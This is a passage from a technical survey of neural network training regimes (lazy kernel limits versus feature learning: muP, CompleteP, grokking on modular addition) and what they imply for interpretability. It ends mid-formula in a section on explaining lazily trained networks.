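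The dichotomy classifies limits, and a finite network can lie anywhere between them. The proof also covers only fully connected networks, trained for a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu cite a simple model in which a large learning rate pushes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. They see no contradiction, because the number of steps in this example isn't fixed, but the example limits what the theorem implies about very long training runs.

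### Maximal updates in every layer

A linear network with two hidden layers, f = VWUx, shows why features stop moving in the standard parameterization as the width n grows. The first hidden layer h = Ux has n entries of order 1, and the output weights V are each about 1/√n. A gradient step on the middle matrix W changes the output by ηχ(V·V)(h·h). Since V·V is about 1 and h·h is about n, the learning rate η must be about 1/n to keep the output from exploding. Each neuron in the second hidden layer then shifts by only about 1/√n.

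Yang and Hu fix this by dividing the output by another √n, which makes the effective output weights about 1/n each. The product V·V then falls to 1/n, so η can be a constant. Neurons in the second hidden layer and the output now shift by an amount of order 1. The first hidden layer still barely changes because the error signal reaching it is only about 1/n. With 10,000 neurons per layer, a first-layer neuron would shift by about 0.0001. Multiplying the first layer's learning rate by n fixes this too, and the result is µP.

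The table gives the scalings for the weights as they act on the activations, omitting constants that do not depend on n. It also gives the learning rates for Adam, the optimizer developers use for most large models.

| Weights | Initial size, standard | Initial size, µP | Gradient descent rate, standard | Gradient descent rate, µP | Adam rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 1 | 1 | 1/n | n | 1 |
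| Hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

Yang and Hu tested the predicted learning rates on networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In the standard parameterization, the largest usable learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the network's width. In µP it stayed the same at every width, which is one reason developers can tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

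What makes the update "maximal" is easiest to see by splitting up the change in a layer, as Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, do for a fully connected network. To first order,

Δhˡ⁺¹ = ΔWˡ φ(hˡ) + Wˡ Δφ(hˡ).

The term with ΔWˡ comes from changes in the layer's own weights, and the other term passes on changes from earlier layers. A layer whose weights never moved could still show large changes in its activations because its inputs had changed. µP rules this out by requiring that the contribution from each layer's own weight changes not vanish as n grows. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable abc-parameterization that meets this requirement and also lets changes in the features reach the output through the initial output weights.

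Other feature-learning rules do not give every weight matrix a maximal update, and any matrix without one effectively stays at its random initial value in the infinite-width limit. In the linear example with only the output rescaled, for instance, the middle layer learns but the input layer does not. A theorem that a network learns features may therefore be true of its last hidden layer without establishing much about the earlier layers, where an interpretability researcher might look for edge detectors or simple grammatical features. To tell which layers had learned, one would need to compare the weights as well as measure how much the activations change.

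### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu also calculated how well infinitely wide µP networks perform on two tasks that depend on learned representations. For one of these, Word2Vec, they trained a linear network with one hidden layer to predict words from the words around them, then used the hidden layer to answer analogy questions, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The smaller of their two training texts was the first 100 million characters of a cleaned copy of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 71,291 words, and the larger had a vocabulary of 142,276 words.

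| Analogy accuracy | Smaller text | Larger text |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | 0% | 0% |
| µP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| µP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| µP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |

In the kernel limit, the word vectors are random, so the answer is a guess from the whole vocabulary. The µP networks improved as they widened, rising toward the infinite-width result. If width weakened learned features, performance would have fallen instead.

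The other task was to recognise handwritten characters from very few examples. Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The model gets one drawing of each of five characters absent from its training data and must then classify new drawings of them. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Yang and Hu used a training method that searches for initial weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. A linear network with a hidden layer of only eight neurons reached 64.54%, against 41.68% for the kernel limit of the same design. Accuracy again rose with width toward that of the µP limit. Although linear, the µP limit also beat kernels derived from networks with ReLU neurons, so learning features mattered more than nonlinearity on this task.

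These experiments favour feature learning more than most would. The analogy test reads answers directly from the hidden layer, which training does not change in the kernel limit. On CIFAR-10, where only the final output counts, Arora and colleagues found a smaller gap between kernels and trained networks. The µP results also come from linear networks with one hidden layer, because the computation needed to find the exact limit of a nonlinear network generally grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu compared the theory with networks that had quadratic activations and up to two hidden layers, at widths of 1,024 and 4,096. They found good agreement, but only over a few steps.

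### Adam and the use of pretraining

Adam rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts. A network trained with Adam can still be lazy, even though the rescaling amplifies small gradients. Yang and Littwin (2023) prove in *Tensor Programs IVb* that optimizers that process each weight's gradients separately, including Adam, also have both a feature-learning limit and a limit in which the features stay fixed. In the fixed-feature limit, a fixed operator turns the current and past errors into a change in the output, but this operator is nonlinear, so doubling an error need not double the correction. The proofs assume smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Yang and Littwin expect the results to carry over.

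The standard parameterization behaves differently under Adam. A hidden neuron has n incoming weights, and because Adam normalises the gradients, each weight moves by about the learning rate even when the error signal is small. If these changes line up with the inputs, the neuron shifts by about n times the learning rate, so a learning rate of 1/n is enough for a shift of order 1. Yang and Littwin remark that the standard parameterization is therefore in the feature-learning regime under Adam when the learning rate is as large as stability allows, and they suggest that this may have contributed to Adam's success. They only outline the reasoning. By a simple estimate, each neuron's shift lines up with its output weight, which has size 1/√n, so the outputs grow as √n. The remark may therefore apply only where training can tolerate growing outputs.

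Yang and Littwin call pretraining "futile" in the NTK limit, since fine-tuning a pretrained network would be no different from fine-tuning a random one. Yang and Hu had proved a similar result for ordinary gradient descent. If a developer pretrains a network in the kernel limit, replaces its output layer and trains on a new task, the result is the same as without pretraining, because the hidden layers still have the same kernels as at initialization. This holds even if all the layers continue to train and the new output layer is itself a deep network.

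The conclusion is weaker when the developer keeps the old output layer, as in the Omniglot experiment. The network then starts the new task with the function it has already learned, which may help even though its features are no better than before. Successful transfer to a new output layer is still evidence against the pure kernel limit. Pretrained language models and image classifiers have long supplied useful features for new tasks in this way, which is why Yang and Hu call the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a theory of practical networks.

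### Lazy blocks in deep residual networks

µP as Yang and Hu define it deals with width and takes the number of layers as fixed. Depth can introduce laziness of its own. In a residual network such as a transformer, each block updates the residual stream h:

hˡ⁺¹ = hˡ + L^(−α) Fₗ(hˡ),

where L is the number of blocks and Fₗ is a small network such as an attention layer. The factor L^(−α) stops the stream from growing out of control as blocks accumulate. At initialization the blocks contribute in random directions, so L of them add up to about √L, and α must be at least 0.5. Dey and colleagues also require each block's weights to contribute about 1/L of the change in the residual stream during training, which caps α at 1.

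Their argument about laziness uses a block that multiplies its input by two weights, F(h) = W₂W₁h. For the block to contribute its share of 1/L, each weight has to move by about L^(α−1). The resulting change in the block's contribution is

L^(−α) (W₂ΔW₁ + W₁ΔW₂ + ΔW₁ΔW₂) h.

The linearized block would give the terms with a single Δ, which have size L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L. The term with both Δs is the nonlinear part, and it has size L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is therefore L^(α−1).

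At α = 0.5 this ratio is 1/√L, which is about a tenth for 100 blocks and keeps falling with depth. At α = 1 the ratio does not depend on depth. Dey and colleagues confirm the 1/√L rate numerically in the two-weight model and extend the argument to attention layers and multi-layer blocks of fixed depth. They call a layer *lazy* with respect to some set of weights if, as width and depth grow, updating those weights at initialization changes the layer just as its linearization would. At α = 1, no layer is lazy with respect to any of the weights, and they name this scaling rule CompleteP, for complete feature learning.

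A network with α = 0.5 meets the usual criterion for feature learning but not a stricter one. Its residual stream changes by order 1, since L blocks each contribute about 1/L. Inside each block, however, the weights stay close to their random starting values, and the block responds to training almost as a linear model would. A researcher could therefore find learned directions in the residual stream even though the individual blocks had changed little. An explanation of how a particular block computes something would have to include much of its random initial structure.

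Dey and colleagues tested the effect on transformer language models of various shapes, trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters outside the layers that convert between tokens and activations. The table gives each model's loss on held-out text and its average accuracy on language benchmarks.

| 1.5-billion-parameter models | µP | α = 0.5 | CompleteP (α = 1) |
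|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Loss, 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Benchmarks, 32 layers | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Benchmarks, 179 layers | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

The 32-layer shape was the most efficient tried at this size, and with it CompleteP reached the same loss as µP using 11.8% fewer arithmetic operations. At 179 layers, it used 34.4% fewer. CompleteP was also the only rule under which the best learning rate for a two-layer model remained the best for models of up to 128 layers.

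It is less clear how much of this gain comes from avoiding lazy blocks. The µP models had no depth factor at all, and Dey and colleagues attribute their growing disadvantage to learning rates that no longer suited the deeper networks. Comparing α = 0.5 with α = 1 is closer to a test of laziness, and α = 0.5 did worse in both shapes, by a wider margin at 179 layers. But the best settings for α = 0.5 also drifted with depth, so poor tuning could explain some of that gap too. Dey and colleagues offer complete feature learning as one possible intuition for why α = 1 works so well.

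The evidence has other limits. The theory holds the amount of training data fixed as models grow, whereas the main experiments increased it along with model size. The estimated savings come from scaling curves based on three model sizes, all much smaller than current frontier models. Theorists also disagree about which infinite-depth limit is right. Earlier work by Greg Yang and others favoured α = 0.5, partly because it lets different layers learn more diverse features. Simon and colleagues note that the residual stream changes smoothly from layer to layer with α = 1, but behaves like a random process with α = 0.5. They consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

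### Attention heads that become identical

Transformers can also grow in the number and size of their attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. Simon and colleagues point out that adding heads and enlarging them may lead to different infinite limits. In some of these limits, the heads in a layer become copies of one another. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024), by Blake Bordelon, Hamza Chaudhry and Cengiz Pehlevan, proves this by induction over training steps. A head's attention pattern comes from comparing two sets of vectors, its queries and its keys. In the limiting equations, a head's keys at each step depend on its earlier queries through an operator that is the same for every head, and a matching operator governs the queries. So if all the heads have had the same attention patterns up to a given step, they will also have the same patterns at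 the next step.

The heads' attention patterns can still change during training in such a limit, but all the heads learn the same thing. Circuit analysis usually depends on heads that do different jobs, so this limit would be a poor guide to any model in which researchers find such differences within a layer. Developers may also avoid the limit by the way they widen their models. Dey and colleagues, for example, fixed each head at 64 dimensions, so their wider transformers had more heads rather than larger ones.

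## What small networks learn in each regime

The theorems about infinite width establish whether neurons can change during training, but not what they come to represent. Small networks are better suited to that second question because researchers can choose the regime, set an artificial task whose solution they already know, and then examine the trained neurons.

### Finding a few relevant directions

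Suppose an input has 100 coordinates but the right output depends on only one of them, or on one weighted sum of them. A network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights toward this relevant direction. Because a fixed kernel's measure of similarity does not depend on the labels, it cannot give that direction more weight and can compensate only with more training examples.

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) calculated how many examples kernel methods need. They drew inputs with d coordinates uniformly from a sphere and studied kernels that treat all directions alike, including the NTK of any fully connected network with the usual random initialization. With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, such a kernel can fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. To beat a constant guess on the target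 x₁³ − 3x₁, which involves a single coordinate, it needs on the order of d³ examples, or about a million when d is 100. It needs this many because there are roughly d³/6 ways to multiply three coordinates together, and the kernel weights them all equally.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that a single step of feature learning can remove most of this requirement. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of degree q that depends on r directions. They first subtract the best linear fit from the labels. Then they take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights) set to erase the initial weights, leaving only the gradient. Finally, they redraw the neurons' biases, freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights.

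For a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, the gradient in the first step is approximately −2aHw/√(2π), where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. The target does not vary in irrelevant directions, so multiplying by H removes the irrelevant part of w. After the step, the neurons' input weights are still random, but only within the r directions that affect the target.

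The theorem requires H to have rank r, so that it reveals every relevant direction. Let N be the number of training examples, n the network's width, and κ a number that is large if H is weak in some relevant direction. Suppose that N is at least d²κ²r and d is at least κr^(3/2), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Then, with a suitable penalty on the output weights and a small enough learning rate, the average absolute error on new data exceeds the noise level by at most

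Õ( √(d r^q κ^(2q) / N) + √(r^q κ^(2q) / n) + N^(−1/4) )

with probability at least 0.99. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and the degree q and the noise level stay fixed. For moderate κ, the network therefore needs about d²r + dr^q examples, where the NTK needs d^q. With 100 coordinates, one relevant direction and a polynomial of degree four, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100 million, ignoring constants.

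Damian and colleagues tested this on ten-dimensional inputs. The target was the sum of a quadratic and a quartic function of one coordinate, each contributing half the variance. The NTK and a model with random hidden weights learned only the quadratic part, so their error levelled off at half its starting value. The network that took one feature-learning step reached an error close to the noise level. It could also learn a new polynomial of the same direction by retraining only its output layer, and the number of new examples it needs does not grow with the input dimension d. Yang and Hu's theorem rules out this kind of benefit from pretraining in the kernel limit.

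Feature learning does not make every such target easy to learn. For x₁³ − 3x₁ on its own, the second derivative is 6x₁, which averages to zero, so H is also zero and gives the first gradient step no useful signal.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a cleaner example, comparing the targets x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ on inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. A two-layer network with mean-field scaling can learn the sum from about d examples, but it cannot learn the lone product from so few. With the sum, the network can find x₁ from the first term, which makes x₂ easy to find from x₁x₂, and then x₃ from x₁x₂x₃. With the lone product, it would have to find all three variables at once.

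In a sequel, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz define a target's *leap* as the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are added in the most favourable order. They conjecture that a network with d inputs that sees a fresh example at every step needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target of leap L, or about d steps if the leap is 1. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks under technical assumptions. They also trained a network of 300 neurons on 100 inputs, with a target whose four terms involved the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The loss had long plateaus and dropped each time the network learned the next group of variables. On one of these plateaus, the network would contain only some of the features it eventually learns.

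Some of the difficulty comes from using each example only once. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network that takes gradient steps on the same batch twice can learn a polynomial of one direction from about d examples, whatever the polynomial's degree. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) concerns targets with several directions. According to the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), reusing a batch has much the same effect as transforming the labels, which can reveal a direction that is hard to detect from the original labels. For instance, squaring x₁³ − 3x₁ changes its average second derivative from zero to 36.

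Feature learning has an advantage on all these targets because only a few of many equally prominent directions are relevant. The advantage is smaller on photographs. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that networks trained on more than about 1,000 examples of staircase-like targets outperformed their own NTKs by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its NTK performed about equally well up to about 10,000 examples.

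### XOR on a torus

Sample counts show that the feature-learning network has learned something, but not what its hidden layer looks like. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) compared the hidden layers directly in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*. Each input is a pair of angles, given to the network as their cosines and sines, so the possible inputs form a torus in four dimensions. The correct output is 1 if exactly one angle lies between 0 and π, and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation XOR. An angle lies in that range when its sine is positive, so the cosines are irrelevant.

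Brandon and colleagues set the regime by changing the size of the initial weights. With small initial weights, a network of 100 hidden neurons learned to ignore the cosines, and its activations occupied few dimensions. With large initial weights, the network fitted its training data, but its input weights remained random, nearly perpendicular projections of all four inputs.

They also left a square patch of the torus out of the training data, and only the feature-learning network gave the right answers there. Its weights suggest that this is because it ignores cosines. The angles θ and π − θ have the same sine, so a network that ignores cosines must treat them alike, and training on one also determines its answer for the other. In the feature-learning network, the surface formed by the hidden activations folds sharply near the centre of each class, where θ and π − θ meet. In the lazy network,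 the surface is mostly flat, with small bumps in random places.

The regime does not fully determine the solution, however. When Brandon and colleagues gave a network two hidden layers, the first turned each angle into a nearly binary signal and the second combined the signals. A network with one hidden layer did both steps at once and performed about as well. Only the two-layer network's circuit diagram would show the steps as separate parts.

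Alexander van Meegen and Haim Sompolinsky found that the activation function determines whether wide feature-learning networks trained to classify form a sparse code, in which a few neurons respond to each class, or a redundant one, in which many neurons carry the same response. Removing a single neuron, a common test of its importance, could seriously damage the code in a sparse network but barely affect it in a redundant one, even when both networks have learned features.

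### Modular addition and its Fourier solution

Modular addition is the best-understood case of a network learning an intelligible algorithm. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after division by p, usually a prime. If p is 61, the answer for 40 and 30 is 9. The network receives each number as a list of 61 entries, all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position, so nothing in the input indicates that 40 is next to 41. In a typical experiment, the network trains on about half of the 3,721 possible pairs and has to predict the answers for the rest.

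A fixed kernel does badly here because, with this encoding, standard kernels can compare two pairs only by whether their first numbers match and whether their second numbers match. The training pairs most similar to 40 + 30 are therefore pairs such as 40 + 31 and 12 + 30. None of these has the answer 9, so they all favour wrong answers. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found that ordinary kernel machines fitted the training pairs perfectly but scored close to zero on the others, which is lower than usual even for models that generalise poorly.

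The solution that networks learn places the numbers around a clock face. Number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p and the frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the clock in total. Angles wrap around by themselves, so adding two angles adds the numbers modulo p. A two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs can do this with neurons of the form

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ))²,

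where the phases φ and ψ vary from neuron to neuron. Multiplying out the square produces the term

2 cos(ωa + φ) cos(ωb + ψ) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ),

which contains a wave in a + b. Now let the neuron's output weight for each possible answer c be cos(ωc + φ + ψ). If the phases are spread evenly over the neurons that share a frequency, all the unwanted terms average out. What remains is proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

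With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because the cosines all peak together only at the right answer. For p = 61 there are 30 distinct frequencies, and their cosines add up to 30 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

In 2023, Andrey Gromov described a solution of this kind for two-layer networks, and Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a related one from a one-layer transformer. According to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026), the transformer's vector for each number a holds the sine and cosine of ωa, and attention combines the vectors for a and b into the sine and cosine of ω(a + b). In the general form given by Mallinar and colleagues, the algorithm takes the Fourier transform of each number's list, multiplies the two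 transforms frequency by frequency, and compares the product with the transform of each possible answer.

This meets even a strict definition of a mechanistic explanation. The features are waves that a person can plot, the circuit implements a trigonometric identity, and neither is present in the random starting weights.

### Grokking as a change of regime

Networks trained on modular addition often show *grokking*, in which they reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs early, stay near zero on the rest for a long time, and then quickly generalise. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this is a move from lazy training to feature learning. In their account, the network first fits the training pairs much as a fixed kernel would, which doesn't help it on new pairs, and it generalises only later, when its features change. Lyu, Jin and colleagues developed a similar two-phase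 account, as did Mohamadi, Li and colleagues. If these accounts are right, one training run can pass through both regimes, and the interpretable circuit forms during feature learning.

The accounts need to explain why the features keep changing once the training error is almost gone. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that weight decay causes this by preventing the error from reaching zero. They study networks in which multiplying every weight by a constant s multiplies the output by s^D. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, D is 2.

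Suppose the tangent kernel is roughly constant during the initial fit, and consider one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue μ. Let y be the target's component along this eigenvector and e the error that remains in it. Training reduces the error at the rate μe. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the output, which is y − e, at the rate Dλ(y − e). The two balance when

e = y · Dλ / (μ + Dλ).

With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, about 2% of the error remains in a component with μ = 1, but two thirds remains in one with μ = 0.01. The remaining error is therefore mostly in the parts of the target that the current features represent poorly.

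This remaining error goes on changing the kernel. Pracher and colleagues simplify the process to a single Fourier component of the task, whose strength in the kernel follows

dμ/dt ≈ ae − 2λμ.

The first term strengthens the component as long as error remains, and the second is weight decay, which shrinks it. The component strengthens slowly because the error is small. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, so halving the weight decay should roughly double the delay. Beyond a critical strength, weight decay should prevent the component from growing enough for the network to generalise, and even stronger decay should prevent the network from fitting the training data.

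Pracher and colleagues trained two-layer networks at every point of an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and found the predicted boundaries and scaling of the delay. A smaller grid of one-block transformers gave similar results, although transformers do not satisfy the scaling assumption. The timing is weak evidence for feature learning because, as the paper acknowledges, linear models with weight decay can grok on the same timescale with fixed features. Stronger evidence is that Fourier structure kept developing in the networks' kernels after training accuracy reached its maximum. The theory also assumes that a is positive (correcting an error along a component strengthens that component in the kernel), which does not follow from the network's symmetries.

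Other experiments cast doubt on a clean switch between regimes. Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the output by α and dividing the learning rate by α². With squared loss and plain gradient descent, this keeps the weight updates similar in size as α changes. Singh and colleagues show that the correction fails for transformers trained with cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Larger values of α delayed generalisation when they applied the correction, but smaller values delayed it when they left the learning rate unchanged. An experimenter's choice of learning rate could therefore reverse their conclusions about laziness.

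Singh and colleagues also found that features changed throughout training, including while test performance was poor. How long this period lasted depended heavily on where the transformer normalised its activations. Four versions, including one without normalisation, all learned periodic embeddings, but at very different speeds. In the two-layer networks of Mallinar and colleagues, one measure of feature quality rose almost steadily from the start of training. Another began to improve late for addition and subtraction but early for multiplication and division.

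These findings are consistent with features that improve gradually while accuracy rises suddenly. The theory of Pracher and colleagues also allows for this, because a prediction becomes correct only when the right answer scores higher than every other answer, and many held-out pairs can reach that point at about the same time. Researchers agree that the network learns the Fourier features and does not generalise without them, but they disagree about whether the early phase is truly lazy.

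Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, compare the memorising and generalising solutions without explaining how training gets from one to the other. They use the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A lower coefficient means that the solution constrains the weights less. They derive formulas for it in networks with squared activations and describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising one with a low coefficient. A Bayesian learner with enough data would prefer the generalising solution, but this does not determine when gradient descent will find it.

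### Kernel machines that find Fourier features

So far, intelligible structure has appeared only where a network learned features. Mallinar and colleagues tested whether it needs a neural network at all. They used a *recursive feature machine*, which alternates between fitting a kernel machine and changing the kernel:

1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel such as k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)², where M starts as the identity matrix.
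2. Calculate how sensitive the fitted function f is to each direction of the input, using the average gradient outer product G = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Replace M with the square root of G, so that directions to which f is sensitive count for more, and return to the first step.

The method uses no gradient descent on weights, and its training error is zero in every round. For addition modulo 61, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then jumped to 100%. The test loss did not predict the jump, but changes in the matrix M did. M gradually developed stripes, because the entry linking a value of the first number to a value of the second came to depend only on their sum or difference. A matrix with this pattern is called *circulant*. The Fourier transform turns a circulant matrix into a list of weights, one per frequency, so M had come to represent the numbers as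 waves.

Mallinar and colleagues trained neural networks with 1,024 squared-activation neurons on half of the pairs. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first-layer weight matrix, had the same stripes, and its correlation with the square root of the network's own G was above 0.92 for all four arithmetic operations. They also proved that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant matrices, one for each possible answer, carries out the Fourier algorithm for modular subtraction exactly when trained on the whole table.

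Mallinar and colleagues reasonably call this procedure feature learning. Yang and Hu's definition does not apply, because it is stated in terms of activations and a kernel machine has no hidden neurons. But M changes in response to the labels, so two inputs that were dissimilar in the first round may be similar in the tenth, and lazy training rules out this kind of change. On that view, the result is evidence against explanations of grokking that depend on neurons, weight norms or gradient descent, but not evidence that interpretable structure can arise without feature learning.

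Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the claim that feature learning is necessary. They built circulant matrices from random numbers, transformed the inputs with them, and trained a standard kernel machine on the result. Although its kernel stayed fixed, the machine generalised better than the recursive version, which had to learn the structure from the data. The transformed inputs also helped neural networks. With 17.5% of the pairs used for training, networks given these inputs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

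A predictor can therefore rely on intelligible Fourier structure without having learned any features. Here, people built the structure into the inputs after seeing it in trained models. The claim that such structure must come from training is defensible for a network that starts with random weights and uninformative inputs, because it has no other source of structure.

### Feature learning without useful features

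The converse claim, that feature learning is enough to produce meaningful structure, has less support. Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but there is no rule for it to learn, so a good measure of useful features should differ between the two cases.

Most measures did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled labels. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by a similar amount with both. For fully connected networks trained on staircase-like targets, the NTK at first seemed to change more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. This difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, although the scaling had little effect on the network's error on new data. They also counted how many components of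 the last hidden layer's kernel were needed to account for 95% of the output, but the count did not distinguish true from shuffled labels either.

One measure that did better was how much of a layer's representation is reserved for each input feature. With 20,000 examples and true labels, the first layer reserved its space for a few inputs and left almost none for the others, as one would hope when only a few inputs matter. This pattern was absent with shuffled labels. It faded in deeper layers even with true labels, and a researcher could not have checked it without already knowing which inputs were relevant.

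These results show that a large change in a network's kernel is poor evidence that the network has learned a rule. However, they concern generalisation, and a network that memorises may still contain a mechanism worth describing, such as a lookup table.

Leonardo Petrini and colleagues found that feature learning can also make fully connected networks less accurate at classifying images than lazy training does. They argue that feature learning makes the representation sparse, so the output depends on fewer directions and varies less smoothly. This helps when most directions are irrelevant, as in the staircase targets, but hurts when the target changes smoothly across many directions. A lazy network can do well in that case if its initial kernel already suits the task.

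Chou and colleagues add that representations can change in more than two ways. For example, the cloud of activations for a class can shrink or lose dimensions, and either change can make the class easier to separate. They found distinct stages within a training run and different strategies under different training settings, which a single scale from lazy to rich would miss.

Learned features may be hard to recognise even when they are useful and mathematically simple. When Mallinar and colleagues trained on modular multiplication instead of addition, the learned matrix looked patternless. The stripes appeared only after they reordered its rows and columns by discrete logarithm. This ordering lists the numbers from 1 to p − 1 as successive powers of one of them, which turns multiplication into addition. They knew to try it because of a standard result in group theory, and they point out that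 in other settings nobody may have a comparable insight.

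## What can be explained in a lazily trained network

Training changed the hidden representations of the networks that learned clock-face waves and of those that ignored irrelevant cosines. The argument against interpretability depends on lazily trained networks, whose hidden representations do not change in this way, and its second premise is that these networks have no learned structure to find. The discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* contains arguments for and against that premise, and a short calculation settles much of the disagreement.

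### The argument over combinations of neurons

John Wentworth first objected that the post's argument that neurons barely move described only a single step of gradient descent, when the converged network is what matters. The author replied that the original NTK proof covers many steps, and Wentworth accepted this.

Wentworth's objection about combinations of neurons drew on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of activations that vary most across inputs. He expected PCA to find exactly the directions along which training had moved the activations, because those movements would be correlated across inputs.

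The author replied by estimating that the initial activations of √n neurons sum to about n^(1/4), which is much larger than any change of order 1. Wentworth pointed out that this estimate assumes a random combination of neurons, and a useful combination would not be random. The author then conceded that a sum can change appreciably if it weights each neuron by its effect on the output, and suspected but did not prove that such sums account for all the appreciable changes.

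### How far 10,000 neurons move

The table compares several ways of adding up the activations in the network with one hidden layer and 10,000 neurons, where each activation starts at around 1 and moves by around 0.01. A "matched" sum adds the activations that increased and subtracts those that decreased, so every shift counts positively.

| Sum of activations | Typical initial size | Change from training |
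|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 neurons, matched | 10 | 1 |
| All 10,000, matched | 100 | 100 |
| All 10,000, random signs | 100 | 1 |

The estimate is right for 100 neurons but fails for the whole layer, where the change is as large as the initial value. The activation vector has a length of about 100, and training shifts it by about 1. The component of the initial activations along the direction of the shift is also only about 1, so the shift is easy to see in that direction. Along a random direction, the shift measures about 0.01 and is nearly invisible.

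PCA would probably still miss the shift. If the inputs have 100 coordinates and the neurons are ReLUs, the activations at initialization have a variance of about 25 along each of 100 directions that follow the input coordinates. The shift adds a variance of about 1 along its own direction, so PCA would rank it below all 100.

A *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of activations, could detect the shift if its weights aligned with it. But that weighted sum is essentially the one the output layer computes. In a network trained to tell cats from dogs, the probe would recover the network's cat-or-dog output rather than an intermediate feature such as whiskers.

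The update rule makes this more precise. Let g(xⱼ) be the list of the output's sensitivities to each hidden neuron on training input xⱼ. In the lazy limit, training shifts the inputs to the hidden neurons on a new input x by

Δh(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ (xⱼ · x) g(xⱼ),

where cⱼ is the total correction that example j called for during training. Every shift is therefore a combination of the sensitivity vectors, which confirms the author's suspicion for networks with one hidden layer. The only thing about x that affects the shift is its raw similarity to the training inputs. If the inputs are photographs, that means similarity pixel by pixel.

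A probe trained from scratch might still detect whiskers, because 10,000 random functions of a photograph preserve a lot of information about it. But it would do about as well on the network before training. The inner product of two activation vectors can be as large as 10,000, and training changes it by only about 1, which hardly affects a probe fitted to far fewer examples than there are neurons. Running the same probe on the initial weights, as a randomized control, would reveal that training contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

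The two also argued about transfer to new tasks. Wentworth noted that a network trained on an old task starts the new one from a different function, which can speed up training and affect which of many possible solutions it reaches. The author considered this transfer minimal because, if eyes matter in both tasks, the old training helps only if they affect the answer in the same way, and it would hurt if the new task's labels were reversed. Wentworth found one study that seemed to show transfer with the NTK. The author read it and found that the researchers had trained the network normally before computing the kernel, so the kernel's features were learned.

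### Explanation by examples and by eigenfunctions

A lazy network does allow other kinds of explanation, some of them more exact than anything available for an ordinary network. If the initial output is zero, the kernel formula for its prediction can be written as

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

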